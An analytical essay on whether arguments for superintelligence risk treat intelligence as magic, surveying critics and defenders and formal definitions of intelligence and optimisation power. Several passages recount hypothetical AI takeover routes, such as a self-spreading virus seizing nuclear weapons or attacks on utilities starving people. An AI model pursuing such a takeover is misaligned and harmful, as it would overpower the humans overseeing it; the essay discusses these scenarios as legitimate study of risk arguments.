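# Do arguments for superintelligence risk treat intelligence as magic?

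## What does the charge of treating intelligence as magic say?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers argue that building one could end in catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, because it would be able to overpower humanity and might do so. Critics reply that this argument treats intelligence as magic, meaning a power without limits whose workings nobody can describe. This objection, the magic charge, concerns what a superintelligence could do. Whether it would try to do harm is a separate question with its own literature.

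Readers of The Argument, an online magazine, had a typical version of this dispute. One thought it was trivially true that machines free of the limits of biology could outsmart people if they wanted to. Another objected that planning well is different from getting your way, since plenty of academics are much smarter than the people who run the country and gain almost nothing from it. This reader wrote that the claim needed "an actual specific argument about the relationship between ASI and humans" (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). The reply was that, all else being equal, a more intelligent person is better able to get their way. The objector had asked how the machine would win and was told again that it would be smarter.

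Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes how the argument tends to go. Speculative writers imagine an AI that crosses air gaps (the physical separation of a secure computer from any network) or builds nanomachines out of simple components. More sober people reply that such things may be physically impossible, and that no amount of intelligence makes the impossible possible. The speculative writers then compare us to a chimpanzee in a tree, which feels safe from humans because it cannot conceive of ladders, arrows or helicopters. The analogy is a good reason to doubt our own judgments about what is impossible. But it equally supports every power anyone attributes to a superintelligence, including powers that physics does rule out, and critics take that as proof that such arguments treat intelligence as magic.

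### The premise under attack

The case for risk comes in many versions. What most of them share fits into four lines:

1. Humans can build a system far more intelligent than themselves.
2. That system could overpower humanity if it tried.
3. It might try.
4. So there is a real risk that it overpowers humanity.

The second line is the capability premise, and the magic charge attacks only that premise. People also object to other parts of the argument, and those objections are easy to confuse with this one. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that the AI companies are many technical innovations away. His objection leaves open what a superintelligence could do if one existed. Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial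 Superintelligence* uses the word "magic" to answer doubts about whether one can be built. It argues that if there is nothing magical about the human brain, then we can imagine machines with all the same cognitive abilities. That reasoning is sound, but it supports only the claim that such machines are possible, not the claim that a better brain could defeat eight billion people.

The Intrinsic Perspective newsletter's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes a purer version of the magic charge because it disputes only the capability premise. It grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a machine tomorrow that is a hundred times smarter than a human in every domain of problem-solving. The essayist still wouldn't worry, arguing that the fear treats the machine like Doctor Who, a television protagonist who can win in any situation by pure intelligence, even from inside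 a box buried underground. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* also targets the capability premise, retelling the risk story as one about a "quasi-magical entity" that gains enormous powers by outsmarting us through deception, force or persuasion.

Defenders rely on the premise to different degrees. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (an "x-risk" is an existential risk, one to humanity's survival or its whole future) includes a version in which superhuman systems accumulate power and resources gradually, without any dramatic event, because their far greater intelligence makes these easier for them to acquire than for people. The post also raises the possibility that catastrophe might not require exceptional intelligence, since minds only mildly beyond our own could come up with highly destructive ideas. The magic charge applies less to that possibility, because a critic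 who finds a godlike machine absurd may still find a slightly better weapons designer credible.

### Being clever and getting one's way

How much we must believe to accept the capability premise depends on what a superintelligence is. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a layman's introduction from 2016, calls it a mind much more intelligent than any human. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use a much more demanding definition. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Programs that are superhuman in only one domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not qualify.

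The bar set for superintelligence affects which premise is harder to defend. The world has long experience of containing the cleverest person alive, so a machine that only outthinks that person is not obviously a threat to everyone. If the machine outthinks an entire research field, the capability premise is much easier to believe, but it is harder to believe that humans can build such a machine.

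"Intelligence" can also mean cognitive ability or optimisation power. Cognitive ability is skill at mental tasks such as reasoning, learning and planning, measured apart from its effects on the world. Optimisation power is the ability to steer the world into outcomes that rank high by one's own goals. Exams can roughly measure cognitive ability, but they don't measure optimisation power. A brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement keeps all her cognitive ability but loses nearly all her optimisation power. A dull heir to a throne may have a great deal of optimisation power despite having little cognitive ability.

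Much of the misunderstanding arises because the two sides mean different things by "intelligence". *What's so dangerous about AI anyway?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a doubter who pictures an AI that is better at calculus, stores more facts and can state a probability to eight digits, and who sees no danger in any of this. That doubter is thinking of cognitive ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for extinction risk in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, speak instead of prediction and steering. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, points to mathematics for scoring predictions, and steering is nearly the same as optimisation power. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, thinks most talk about superintelligence is conceptually confused, and his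 first example is the notion of intelligence as cognitive ability.

Developers train and test for cognitive ability, so the claim that humans can build a superintelligence is most naturally read as a claim about cognitive ability. The capability premise, however, is about optimisation power, the ability to steer outcomes. Anyone who moves from one to the other needs to explain how much a given increase in cognitive ability would increase optimisation power against opponents who start out with the armies, the power stations and the off switches. When critics complain of magic, they usually mean that this explanation is missing or bad.

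### Four complaints in one word

An account can be bad in several ways, and "magic" runs at least four of them together.

| Complaint | A sentence that invites it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | "However we lock it up, something that clever will find a way out." | Some account of what the system could not do |
| True by definition | "Intelligence is the ability to get what you want, so a greater intelligence will get what it wants." | A measure of intelligence that leaves open who wins |
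| No mechanism | "It would beat us because it would be smarter than us." | A route from thinking to power, step by step |
| No test | "If you can't see how it would win, that only shows how far above you it is." | An observation that would lower one's confidence |

A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI complained that Yudkowsky and others overstate what even infinite intelligence can achieve. The reader quoted a 2008 line of Yudkowsky's in which a superintelligence connected to a webcam is considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The complaint is about limits, because three frames of video may not contain enough information to single out that theory, however good the mind that looks at them.

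Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world turns a hypothesis about machines into a tautology. Any sufficiently intelligent system is then a world-shaping agent by definition. Such a definition can hide the open question of whether anything engineers are likely to build would count as intelligent in so demanding a sense.

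Ordinary readers most readily demand a mechanism. A commenter on Newport's essay complained that news stories never describe "HOW AI is going to kill us all", given that the machines have no physical presence. Saying "it would be smarter" can be as empty as the answer Molière's doctor gives his examiners, that opium brings sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep. Another commenter did offer a mechanism: a hostile superintelligence could break into the systems that run electricity, water, gas and telecommunications, food would vanish from the shops within weeks, and most people would starve within months. Whether or not this scenario is likely, it has specific steps, and a grid engineer could say which are wrong.

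Critics often raise doubts about limits and about mechanism together. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) examines the forecast that AI would produce molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after it takes over AI research. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in the field, finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did the research itself. But it objects that, unless AIs can do "more or less anything", how soon a technology arrives depends on how hard it is to develop, and hardly anyone has worked that out. The criticism deserves some weight because Epoch AI takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously.

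Internet of Bugs argues in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* that no experiment or evidence could affect the predictions of people who expect disaster. The example given is that when their predictions fail, they move the date and insist that they are still right. This doesn't fully support the accusation, because people who revise a date when the evidence changes are responding to evidence. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is also different from a claim about what it could do.

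### How far each answer reaches

These complaints are independent of one another, and a defender who disposes of one may leave the rest untouched. Take *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay that could hardly be more explicit about limits. Its AI is no god, has no magic powers and does not hack physics; it is just slightly and consistently better than people at making decisions. Yet the essay derives human loss of control from the meaning of a word. Intelligence, on its account, is whatever lets you choose what happens despite active opposition, so to build something more intelligent than all humans is already to hand over control, and "there are no extra argument steps necessary". That clears the essay of the complaint about limits and makes it a textbook case of truth by definition. (It goes on to offer some support from competitive games, where small advantages compound.)

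An argument for superintelligence can accept the laws of physics and still have other gaps. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* agrees that no amount of intelligence overrides a law of nature, but argues that people call much lesser feats magic, including some that other people can do. This is a good answer to someone who says that a superintelligence could do nothing very strange, but it doesn't explain how a takeover would happen. Genewein and colleagues concede more. They say a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list limits ranging from the speed of light to the time it takes to build things. But they add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible, so a reader can accept all of them and still not know whether they rule out a takeover.

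*Superintelligence FAQ*, by contrast, does offer mechanisms, but it runs into trouble too. It begins with the claim that humans have total control over lions thanks to intelligence alone, then raises the objection that a single human dropped among lions with no tools would be ripped to shreds. Its answer is that a superintelligence would start with all of human civilisation to manipulate. It might write a virus that fills the spare memory of every computer in the world with copies of itself, use it to gain control of nuclear weapons, and bargain for the resources to set up an industrial base. A security specialist can challenge these steps. The first, however, assumes a virus that no computer anywhere resists, so the complaint about limits applies again. The FAQ also suggests that a pattern of buzzes and hums could hypnotise whoever heard it. It admits that this sounds silly, but replies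 that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions and that one should expect the unexpected. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against a claim defended this way.

Whether a claim can be tested is also a separate question from whether it describes a mechanism. Suppose someone claims that AI systems with higher scores on cognitive tests will more often beat teams of human experts at negotiation. Anybody can run the contest, but the result will not explain why the winners won. Conversely, a plan for a takeover might spell out every step even though no one could safely try it. Some defenders also keep these questions separate. *Resources for Chapter 6*, another part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and the objection that it cannot break the laws of physics as separate topics.

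### If the charge succeeds

If the critics are right that nobody has given good grounds for the capability premise, the risk argument fails, because its conclusion doesn't follow from the remaining premises. This wouldn't show that a superintelligence would be safe, since most versions of the magic charge try to show only that the premise lacks support, not that it is false. AI Impacts observes this distinction in its post, which calls the weak places in the risk case "gaps" and says that a gap is not necessarily unfillable.

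The risk is roughly the chance that humans build a superintelligence, times the chance that it could overpower them if it exists, times the chance that it tries given both. With invented figures of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the risk is 4 per cent. If a critic persuades someone to lower the second figure, the capability premise, from 0.8 to 0.2, the risk falls to 1 per cent. That is a large reduction, but 1 per cent is still worrying, and the critic would have to prove the premise false to bring the risk to zero.

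Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, discuss the sceptical view that AI becomes an existential threat only if every condition in a chain holds, so that one failure would "negate the apocalypse". They call this incorrect, arguing that AI already does harm and that the danger grows as machines become more sophisticated. This reply doesn't defend the risk argument, because present harm doesn't show that the capability premise is true. But they are right that danger has sources other than superintelligence. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, still expects "cyber mayhem" from the companies that pursue it.

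The charge also has consequences for optimists. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) considers the proposal that humanity accept a worse climate in the short term in order to develop a superintelligence that would then solve the climate problem. It concludes that we lack sufficient reason to believe that a system able to solve such problems is close enough to justify the gamble. Someone who rejects the capability premise because it lacks a mechanism should ask for one here too. That mechanism could perhaps be less demanding, since people would help a machine repair the climate but would presumably resist one that tried to overpower them.

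## Who has made the charge, and on what grounds?

The most literal version of the charge appeared in March 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum where people had been arguing about superintelligence for years. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, Alexander Kruel (2012), who posted as XiXiDu, complained that other posters used "intelligence" as an explanation when it explained nothing. He modelled the piece closely on a 2007 essay in which Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about the word "emergence", and so applied Yudkowsky's own test to the subject Yudkowsky cared about most. Readers voted the post down, but its comments contain one of the better exchanges on the question.

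### Crossing out the word

Kruel objected to people saying that an artificial general intelligence would have an "intelligence advantage", as if that explained the advantage, and he proposed two tests for such sentences. He had no objection to saying that a machine sorts a list by quicksort, because quicksort is a particular procedure that anyone can look up and check.

Kruel's first test is to delete the reference to intelligence from a claim and see whether the claim loses anything. One example is the claim that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. Kruel thinks we know just as much if we are told only that an AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology. His second test is to replace "intelligence" with "magic". The claim that superhuman intelligence can use the internet to gain physical manipulators becomes the claim that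 superhuman magic can. Kruel suggests that both versions fit exactly the same set of outcomes. He objects that the claims lack a mechanism and that nothing could test them.

One commenter found a flaw in the first test. Deleting the word is harmless there only because the sentence already names the route, nanotechnology. Suppose instead the claim is that the AI will use its superhuman intelligence to do something none of us could foresee. Most unforeseeable things would not conquer the world, so we need a word for whatever picks out the few that would. The commenter is right, but the point also supports Kruel, because it means that claims rely on the word most when they name no route.

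Scott Alexander, then posting as Yvain, made the best-known reply. If I say that the cheetah will win the race because it is very fast, I have told you something. It might have won because it had a head start, or because the other animals weren't trying. In the same way, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" sets his victories apart from those of a general with more men, better weapons or more luck. Neither statement goes down to the lowest level. We could go on to the cheetah's muscles or the general's synapses, but nobody demands that a history of the First World War begin with the electrons in Gavrilo Princip's brain. An explanation becomes mysterious, Alexander suggested, only when it explains something on one level by pointing to something on the same level. By that standard it is acceptable to say that an AI would conquer Rome because it was intelligent. (Alexander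 had asked the forum the day before how a modern person would take over ancient Rome.)

In a follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, Kruel conceded that the word "intelligence" explains something, but argued that the concept is too vague for anyone to estimate how likely or how large an AI's advantage is. He compared it to the scripts of Star Trek. Ron Moore, a former writer on the show, had recalled that the writers typed "tech" whenever a plot needed resolving, and science consultants supplied the proper words later. A commenter thought this went too far, since a vague answer can still carry information. If you ask where your keys are, being told that they exist doesn't help you find them, but you would want to know if they didn't exist.

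Another commenter thought Kruel had overreached but was right about the details. If one side has more soldiers or better weapons, we can put that into a simulation before the battle. That is much harder with "tactical ability", which we mostly measure by setting generals against each other and seeing who wins. Winning is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because one in sixteen equally good generals will win four even battles in a row by luck. Someone replied that such a general has a 93 per cent chance of being skilled, assuming that skill and luck were equally likely beforehand. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption. If only one general in a hundred is a genius who never loses, four straight victories raise the chance that a general is one of them to only about 14 per cent. The commenter concluded that people skip over the details because they treat "being smarter"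 as a basic property, when it is a summary of having got many details right.

I think the cheetah comparison is weaker than it looks for the same reason. We can measure the speed of a cheetah and the other runners before a race, and so predict how much the cheetah should win by. We have no comparable scale that covers both people and superintelligence. Alexander is right that "intelligent" rules out some explanations of a victory. But the capability premise is about the size of an advantage over opponents who start with nearly everything, and Kruel's objection stands on that question.

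A decade later, AI researchers were still making the complaint about mechanism. Togelius (2023) finds it hard to believe in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate. He says the idea rests on very strong assumptions about what intelligence is and what role it plays in the world. He adds that other existential risks, such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, are concrete in a way this one is not.

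### Power without a known limit

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, is more concerned with limits. In a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, he imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late seventeenth century to the present and handing him an iPhone that glows, plays a film and displays his own annotated *Principia*. Newton had split sunlight with a prism but never separated chemistry from alchemy, and Brooks thinks he would have no coherent idea of what the phone was, so he could not tell what it was unable to do. He might assume that it worked forever, as a prism does, and never guess that it needed charging. Since it gave light without fire, he might also think it could turn lead into gold.

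Brooks thinks that people who fear artificial general intelligence are in Newton's position. Nobody knows the properties of such a machine, so in debate it "quickly becomes magical, powerful without limit". When he expresses doubts, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and he replies that this is not an argument. (He also thinks that such claims cannot be falsified, which is the complaint about testing.)

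The example is good, but it applies to underestimates too. Newton would have been wrong about the gold, and so would a friend of his who insisted that nothing so small could carry a voice across an ocean. If we don't know where a device's limits are, we have no grounds for assuming either that it has none or that they are low. Brooks's low opinion of AI in 2017 rested on other grounds, chiefly what the systems of the time could not do, and some of that evidence is now out of date. He wrote that a program able to label a photo of people playing frisbee had no chance of saying whether a person can eat a frisbee. Chatbots now answer questions like that easily.

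Others make the same charge with different metaphors. The LessWrong post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* describes believers in AI catastrophe as treating intelligence as a black box and a cornucopia that can produce any amount of novelty. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, written for a 2019 collection of essays on AI, criticizes the idea of intelligence as "a miraculous elixir with the power to solve any problem". In the argument he attacks, humans used their greater share of this elixir to domesticate or exterminate animals, so a machine with even more of it will do the same to us.

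Pinker instead describes intelligence as a "contraption of gadgets", pieces of software that each hold knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People come equipped to find food, charm mates and bring up children. Computers can simulate the climate or sort millions of accounting records, which people can't. He argues that because different problems need different knowledge, no single quantity of intelligence solves them all. He accuses the pessimists of mistaking a future AI for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle in the universe and calculates the whole future from them. A real system, he says, would have to learn about the world one domain at a time, and no faster than events unfold.

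I find Pinker's point about the demon more persuasive than his point about the gadgets. If a superintelligence has to learn about people by dealing with them, its defenders can't assume it will have perfect foresight when someone first switches it on. But a collection of gadgets can be very powerful, as a modern army is. A machine with a better gadget than ours for every problem that matters in a conflict would be a serious opponent, even if the gadgets had nothing in common. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal. That definition is close to optimisation power, and it allows one system to be more intelligent than another.

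Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, disputes the idea that intelligence can grow without end. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as scientists know, so intelligence is presumably finite too. He then asks what evidence we have that the limit isn't at human level or only slightly above it. That's a fair question, but his comparison doesn't help him answer it, because the limit on speed, the speed of light, is about thirty million times faster than the fastest sprinter.

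*The diminishing returns of intelligence*, an essay in the newsletter Gray Mirror, at least gives a reason for placing the limit low. It describes intelligence as a way of finding patterns in the world, and holds that relatively few patterns are left to find above the level of a very smart human. It accepts that the right request would break into some servers on the internet, but argues that infinite intelligence would not be infinitely better at finding them. Unlike most claims on either side, this one has consequences we can check, since we can count the security holes that machines find and human experts missed.

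### Thinking without doing

Kelly's most influential contribution is the word "thinkism", for the fallacy that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading every paper ever published and thinking about them, because the papers contain too little data, and the data is contradictory. Somebody has to run experiments, which can go no faster than the cells metabolise. Similarly, if physicists were a thousand times smarter but had no particle collider, they would learn nothing new about particles. Simulations help less than one might hope, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and checking what it left out takes ordinary calendar time.

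Kelly's complaint is about mechanism as much as limits, because he asks what happens between the thought and the result. His conclusion is milder than his title. He expects AI to speed up discovery considerably and denies only that the results would be instant. The charge of thinkism therefore counts against scenarios in which a machine develops nanotechnology within a week of waking up, but much less against those in which it has ten years and a laboratory.

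Pinker also writes that without human cooperation, a hostile AI would be an impotent brain in a vat, unable to build the processors, power supplies and robots it needed. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, had made the same point in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. Stephen Hawking was one of the most brilliant people alive, he said, but couldn't get his cat into its carrier if it didn't want to go. Cegłowski expected listeners to object that this was unfair because Hawking was paralysed. He answered that an AI would also begin without a body and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. He expected that Einstein, who could use his arms, would fail with a cat too. He also cited the Australian soldiers whose campaign against emus failed in the 1930s, even though they had machine guns.

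The serious point of these jokes is that superior intelligence doesn't always produce obedience. One reply is that Hawking could have asked somebody else to put the cat in the carrier, and for decades he got a great deal done by asking. The example doesn't show whether an AI could do the same, which would depend on how many people would go along with it and whether they would know what they were helping with.

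François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, developed the point into a general theory in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and that every mind is specialised for the problems its surroundings set. In his view, most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions. If brains were what mattered, he wrote, people with extraordinary IQs would live extraordinary lives and take over the world. He estimated that roughly 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or higher, and observed that people with exceptional minds mostly live ordinary lives. Like the reader of The Argument who observed that clever academics don't run the country, Chollet disputed the inference from cognitive ability to optimisation power.

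Yudkowsky replied within weeks, in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that says, roughly, that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that we face only the problems of one fairly orderly universe, where a brain that evolved among hunter-gatherers could plan a moon landing and a chimpanzee's could not. On Chollet's point about people with high IQs, he argued that all human brains share nearly the same design. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so we can learn little from the careers of clever humans about a mind far outside the human range.

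Alexander had made a similar argument to Kruel. He said a human general would beat a dog every time, no matter how long anyone spent reading Clausewitz to the dog, and he expected intelligence to keep bringing advantages above the human level as it had below it. Kruel replied that people can in principle carry out any computation, so an AI might be faster and less biased than us, but the gap wouldn't be like the one between us and dogs. A third commenter answered that being faster might be enough, since a machine that ran a billion times faster than a person could think, one after another, all the thoughts that humanity thinks in parallel.

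I think Yudkowsky's reply succeeds against the evidence from IQ, but it also means his side can't use clever humans as evidence. That leaves the gap between species, which is a single case of intelligence leading to domination, and its effect is hard to separate from those of language, hands and thousands of years of accumulated culture. Chollet would say that culture was responsible. One reply is that dogs have lived among our culture for a very long time without picking up much of it, so the brain must matter as well. How much it would matter above our own level is an open empirical question, and neither of them had measured it.

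### The charge since 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares in September 2025, gave critics a prominent book to respond to. Reason complains that the book's notion of intelligence makes its claims true by definition. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the case for doom can't be tested, as the investor Marc Andreessen had in 2023. The investment firm Pebblebed, in *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, says that what it calls AI "eschatology" depends on intuitions about a word with no technical definition. It would prefer to argue from computational complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies how hard problems are to compute. Kruel made the same complaint, but Pebblebed also proposes a replacement for the word.

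Several people accept part of the charge and are still afraid of AI. Kelly thinks the chance of a superhuman takeover is above zero and supports work on making AI friendly. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike, and argues that it is worth some preparation but shouldn't govern the rest of our policy.

The commenter who defended Kruel thought that the community treated general intelligence as if it might be magic. This person suspected that the world might have something like perfect play, as a board game does, made up of a finite list of fairly prosaic skills. The commenter saw this as a reason to worry. If perfect play is simple, machines capable of it may not be hard to build, and they could beat us because we execute badly, keep dying and have to relearn the basics in every generation.

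In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks that many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligent systems would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Pinker's objection about a brain in a vat doesn't apply to this argument, because people with hands and laboratories would be using the machine. The charge of thinkism still applies, because somebody would have to run the experiments for a new weapon, and Nielsen's case depends on how much a superintelligence's advice would shorten that work.

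### Where the critics disagree

Some critics doubt that general intelligence is a coherent idea. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because minds differ along many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can. Pinker wonders in passing whether the concept of general intelligence is "even coherent", and Chollet denies that it exists. These critics consider the capability premise badly formed more than false, like the claim that one animal is simply more evolved than another.

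The other group accepts that one mind can be smarter than another but denies that this brings power. The essay in The Intrinsic Perspective takes this view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that our concern should be power, which intelligence does not automatically bring.

A critic can't easily hold both positions. If intelligence isn't a quantity, it can't have diminishing returns, and very smart humans can't already be near the top of the scale. Kelly comes closest to holding both when he says that "smarter" has no meaning and later that physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a collider. Perhaps he grants that people could be smarter only for the sake of argument, but the collider argument is the stronger of the two, and it works only if we know what he means by "a thousand times smarter".

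The two positions also call for different answers. Someone who fears AI can answer the first by dropping the word "intelligence" and listing abilities instead, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and designing weapons. A machine that beat us at all of these would be dangerous whether or not they lay on a single scale, just as humans can cut down the squirrel's tree without knowing where the acorns are. Progress in AI has also weakened the doubts about generality. When Pinker wrote, he could describe every AI system as an idiot savant with little ability to solve problems outside its training. Single models now write software, translate novels and solve math problems.

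None of this answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the second position. To answer them, a defender of the capability premise has to show that the returns to intelligence are high, meaning that an agent achieves much more when its cognitive ability rises and all else stays fixed. A model that outscored every expert on every exam would count against Kelly and Pinker's position, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether those returns are high.

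## Does the definition of intelligence make the risk claim true by definition?

The quickest answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is to define intelligence as success at reaching one's goals, so that more intelligence means getting more of what one wants. Nobody invented this definition to win an argument about AI risk. The AI researcher Shane Legg collected 71 definitions of intelligence. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dismissed those from dictionaries and psychologists as black boxes that rely on unexplained human abilities, but singled out several by AI researchers. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources to achieve goals. Two definitions of this kind come with formulas, but they settle less of the risk argument than one might expect.

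### A score across all environments

Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through what psychologists had written and boiled it down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent. It can be anything that takes in the history of its dealings so far and picks a next action, including a person pushing buttons.
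- μ (mu) is one environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. A very simple one is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads.
- E is the set of all environments that have computable probabilities and rewards that never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that we should expect the agent to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1. Goals enter the formula here, because the agent's goal is whatever earns reward.
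- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up all the terms, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 would score about 0.116. A specialist that earned the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. Legg and Hutter accordingly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, near the bottom, below a crude program that does little more than keep a table of which actions have led to rewards.

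The weights express Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in making decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights could change which agent ranks highest. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Legg and Hutter offer a definition, not a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, admit that getting from the definition to a test "is not straightforward".

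A high score doesn't guarantee success on any particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks, "Yes or No?" If you say yes he hands you the note, and if you say no he pockets it. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player is saying yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. On this definition, intelligent agents make the choices most likely to succeed given what they know.

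The formula doesn't even determine who would win a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity. Our world is one of infinitely many environments, and it isn't a simple one. Even if a program of only 300 bits, about as long as 38 typed characters, could describe our world, its weight would be less than one in 10^90, so an agent could lose everything here and its score would barely change. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, though humans had far more power over the world than any algorithm did in 2007. Anyone who adopts their definition still has to argue that a machine with a high average would also do well in our world.

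### Bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky's measure starts from a single outcome. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, asks us to take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them as the agent would. We count those that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got, divide by the total, and take the logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

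Log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, and the minus sign makes the result positive. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets its favourite, the fraction is 1/1,024 and the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it gets only its 32nd favourite, the fraction is 32/1,024, or 1/32, and it has exerted 5 bits. Twenty bits corresponds to a fraction of about one in a million.

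The result depends on which outcomes we count and on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several formal measures of optimisation relative to a default, which can be what we'd expect if the agent did nothing. On that baseline, an heir who is certain to inherit a throne scores no bits by taking it. The number of bits is also a poor measure of how much of the world an agent disturbs. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, imagines an AI that wants only to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. Half the possible outcomes satisfy it, so it can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a shell of machinery around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone.

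### Where the tautology comes in

If intelligence just means success at reaching goals, then "the more intelligent agent gets its way" means that the agent who is better at getting its way gets its way. That is true by definition, so we learn nothing about machines from it. Reason magazine made this kind of complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

Yudkowsky's measure is especially open to this objection because we calculate the bits from the outcome. When two agents want exactly opposite things, an outcome near the top of one ranking is near the bottom of the other, so the winner gets a high figure and the loser gets close to zero. We can't explain the victory by pointing to the winner's bits. Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, asked in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* what distinguishes this quantity from wealth and power, which also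 let people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains vastly more optimisation power than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into the same problem. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

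Yudkowsky answers the charge of emptiness by proposing that we use some of our evidence to infer what an agent wants, some to infer how powerful it is, and then predict what it will bring about next. This isn't circular, just as we could call someone a good saleswoman purely because of her past sales and still use her record to help predict next year's. But nobody has a record of a superintelligence's dealings with humanity, so a defender of the risk claim has to predict the system's success from something else, and the obvious candidate is its cognitive ability.

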